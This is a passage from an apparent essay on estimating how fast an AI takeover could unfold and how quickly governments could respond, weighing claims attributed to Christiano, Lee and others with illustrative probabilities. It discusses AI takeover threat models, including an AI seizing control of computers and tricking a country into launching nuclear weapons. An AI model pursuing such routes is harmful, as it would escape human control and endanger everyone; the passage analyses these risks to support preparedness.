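This is a sound argument for some preparation. Under the one-year belief, a takeover would have a 4% chance of taking less than a month, which is far too high to ignore when everyone's future is at stake. The argument doesn't require anyone to think such a fast takeover is likely. People go wrong when they start by preparing for the shortest case and end up talking as though they expect it.

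Preparing for the shortest case also doesn't always help most. Again on the one-year belief, cutting the response from three years to six months lowers the chance of being too late by 47 percentage points, from 78% to 31%. Cutting it to one month lowers the chance by another 27 points, and going from one month to one day can lower it by at most four more. A government that put all its preparation into reacting within a day, but still needed three years to agree on what to do, would still have about a 78% chance of being too late.

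A yearly emergency exercise is inexpensive enough to justify even if a month-long takeover is very unlikely. Giving one official permanent power to shut down any data centre within minutes is harder to justify, because the official could make mistakes or abuse the power even when no takeover was happening. To decide whether this is worthwhile, people need to know roughly how likely the shortest case is, so an argument based on caution should also include an estimate.

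### Numbers without a model

A forecaster can state an estimate without being able to calculate it, though one might object that the number is made up. Christiano told his audience at the Hinton Lectures that he had no quantitative model and no group of similar past events from which to calculate the chance of a takeover. He still said it would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could.

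That is consistent, because he presented the figure as a personal judgement. "High risk" could mean 10% to one listener and 90% to another, but "a coin flip" lets them see whether they disagree with him, and by how much. The number is not a measurement, but someone who refuses to give one is not being more careful, because a person who says there will be "no time" has also made an estimate, in a form that nobody can check.

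In his 2022 essay, Christiano guessed that it would take less than a year to get from a world that uses AI only for research and development to one in which AI controls everything and armed robots are everywhere. He gave no calculation, but the guess has a start, an end and a time limit, so someone who has studied robot production can dispute it.

### Confident claims of a long window

People who expect a slow takeover should meet the same standard. Lee wrote in 2024 that it would be "many years—if ever" before AI companies stopped hiring people to oversee the building of new models. He also thought Bostrom's picture of AI reaching superintelligence in minutes, hours or days made no sense because training had become so complicated. For example, Meta used its own Llama models in more than 30 places to select or write training data for Llama 3.1, yet it credited 736 people with helping to create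 that model, up from about 170 for Llama 2.

This is reasonable evidence against a jump within days, at least with the methods of 2024. It is poor evidence for "many years", because a larger staff doesn't show how long those people will be needed. Ruling out a takeover within days also barely changes the chance of one within months. Under the one-year belief, a takeover in less than a week has only about a 0.2% chance, and ruling it out would leave the chance of a takeover within six months at 31%. Ruling out everything under a month would lower that chance only to 28%.

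*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* similarly calls a leap to superhuman intelligence within days or hours "simply absurd", because scientific and engineering projects don't move that fast. But many projects can be finished in a few months, which would still be too short to pass most legislation.

*Contra EY* at least gives a figure for a long window, 30 years, but it gives no probability that the real time will be shorter. The estimate applies only to an AI that wants to survive. For an AI that doesn't care about surviving, the essay lists faster routes, such as tricking a country into launching its nuclear weapons, but sets them aside because people could already do such things without AI, or because they would take decades of trial and error. Only the second reason supports a long window, because an AI doesn't need decades to invent something people can already do.

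### What a usable estimate contains

For others to be able to use an estimate, a forecaster has to define the start and end of the window and give a range with a probability. They should list the stages they think are necessary, so that a reader who believes an AI could manage without new factories can leave that stage out. They should also say whether they assume that people will try to slow AI down.

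Finally, people who claim a short window should say what would change their minds. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* notes that people often confuse fast but gradual progress with a sudden jump. Naming such evidence is easier for those who expect gradual progress, because it ought to produce earlier signs that they can specify in advance. Those who expect a jump can still say which results would make it less likely.

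An estimate of this kind, with invented numbers, might measure the time from the first AI that can do all the research at a leading AI company to the point after which no government could shut it down. It might give a 90% chance that this takes between five weeks and ten years, with a median of one year, if nobody deliberately slows development. It might also assume that the AI needs better software and control of existing computers, but no new robots. The median would fall to six months if AI progress kept accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. It would rise to four years if realistic tests showed that the AI couldn't keep control without robots that nobody had yet built.

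The response time needs an estimate too, and it is much easier to measure. A government could hold an unannounced exercise in which officials receive evidence that a company has lost control of its AI, then record how long they take to reach the point of shutting it down. Suppose they take five months. On the one-year belief, they would have a 27% chance of being too late even if the warning came on the first day. Practice and agreed plans could lower that chance without any new knowledge about AI. If they cut the five months to two weeks, it would fall to about 1%.
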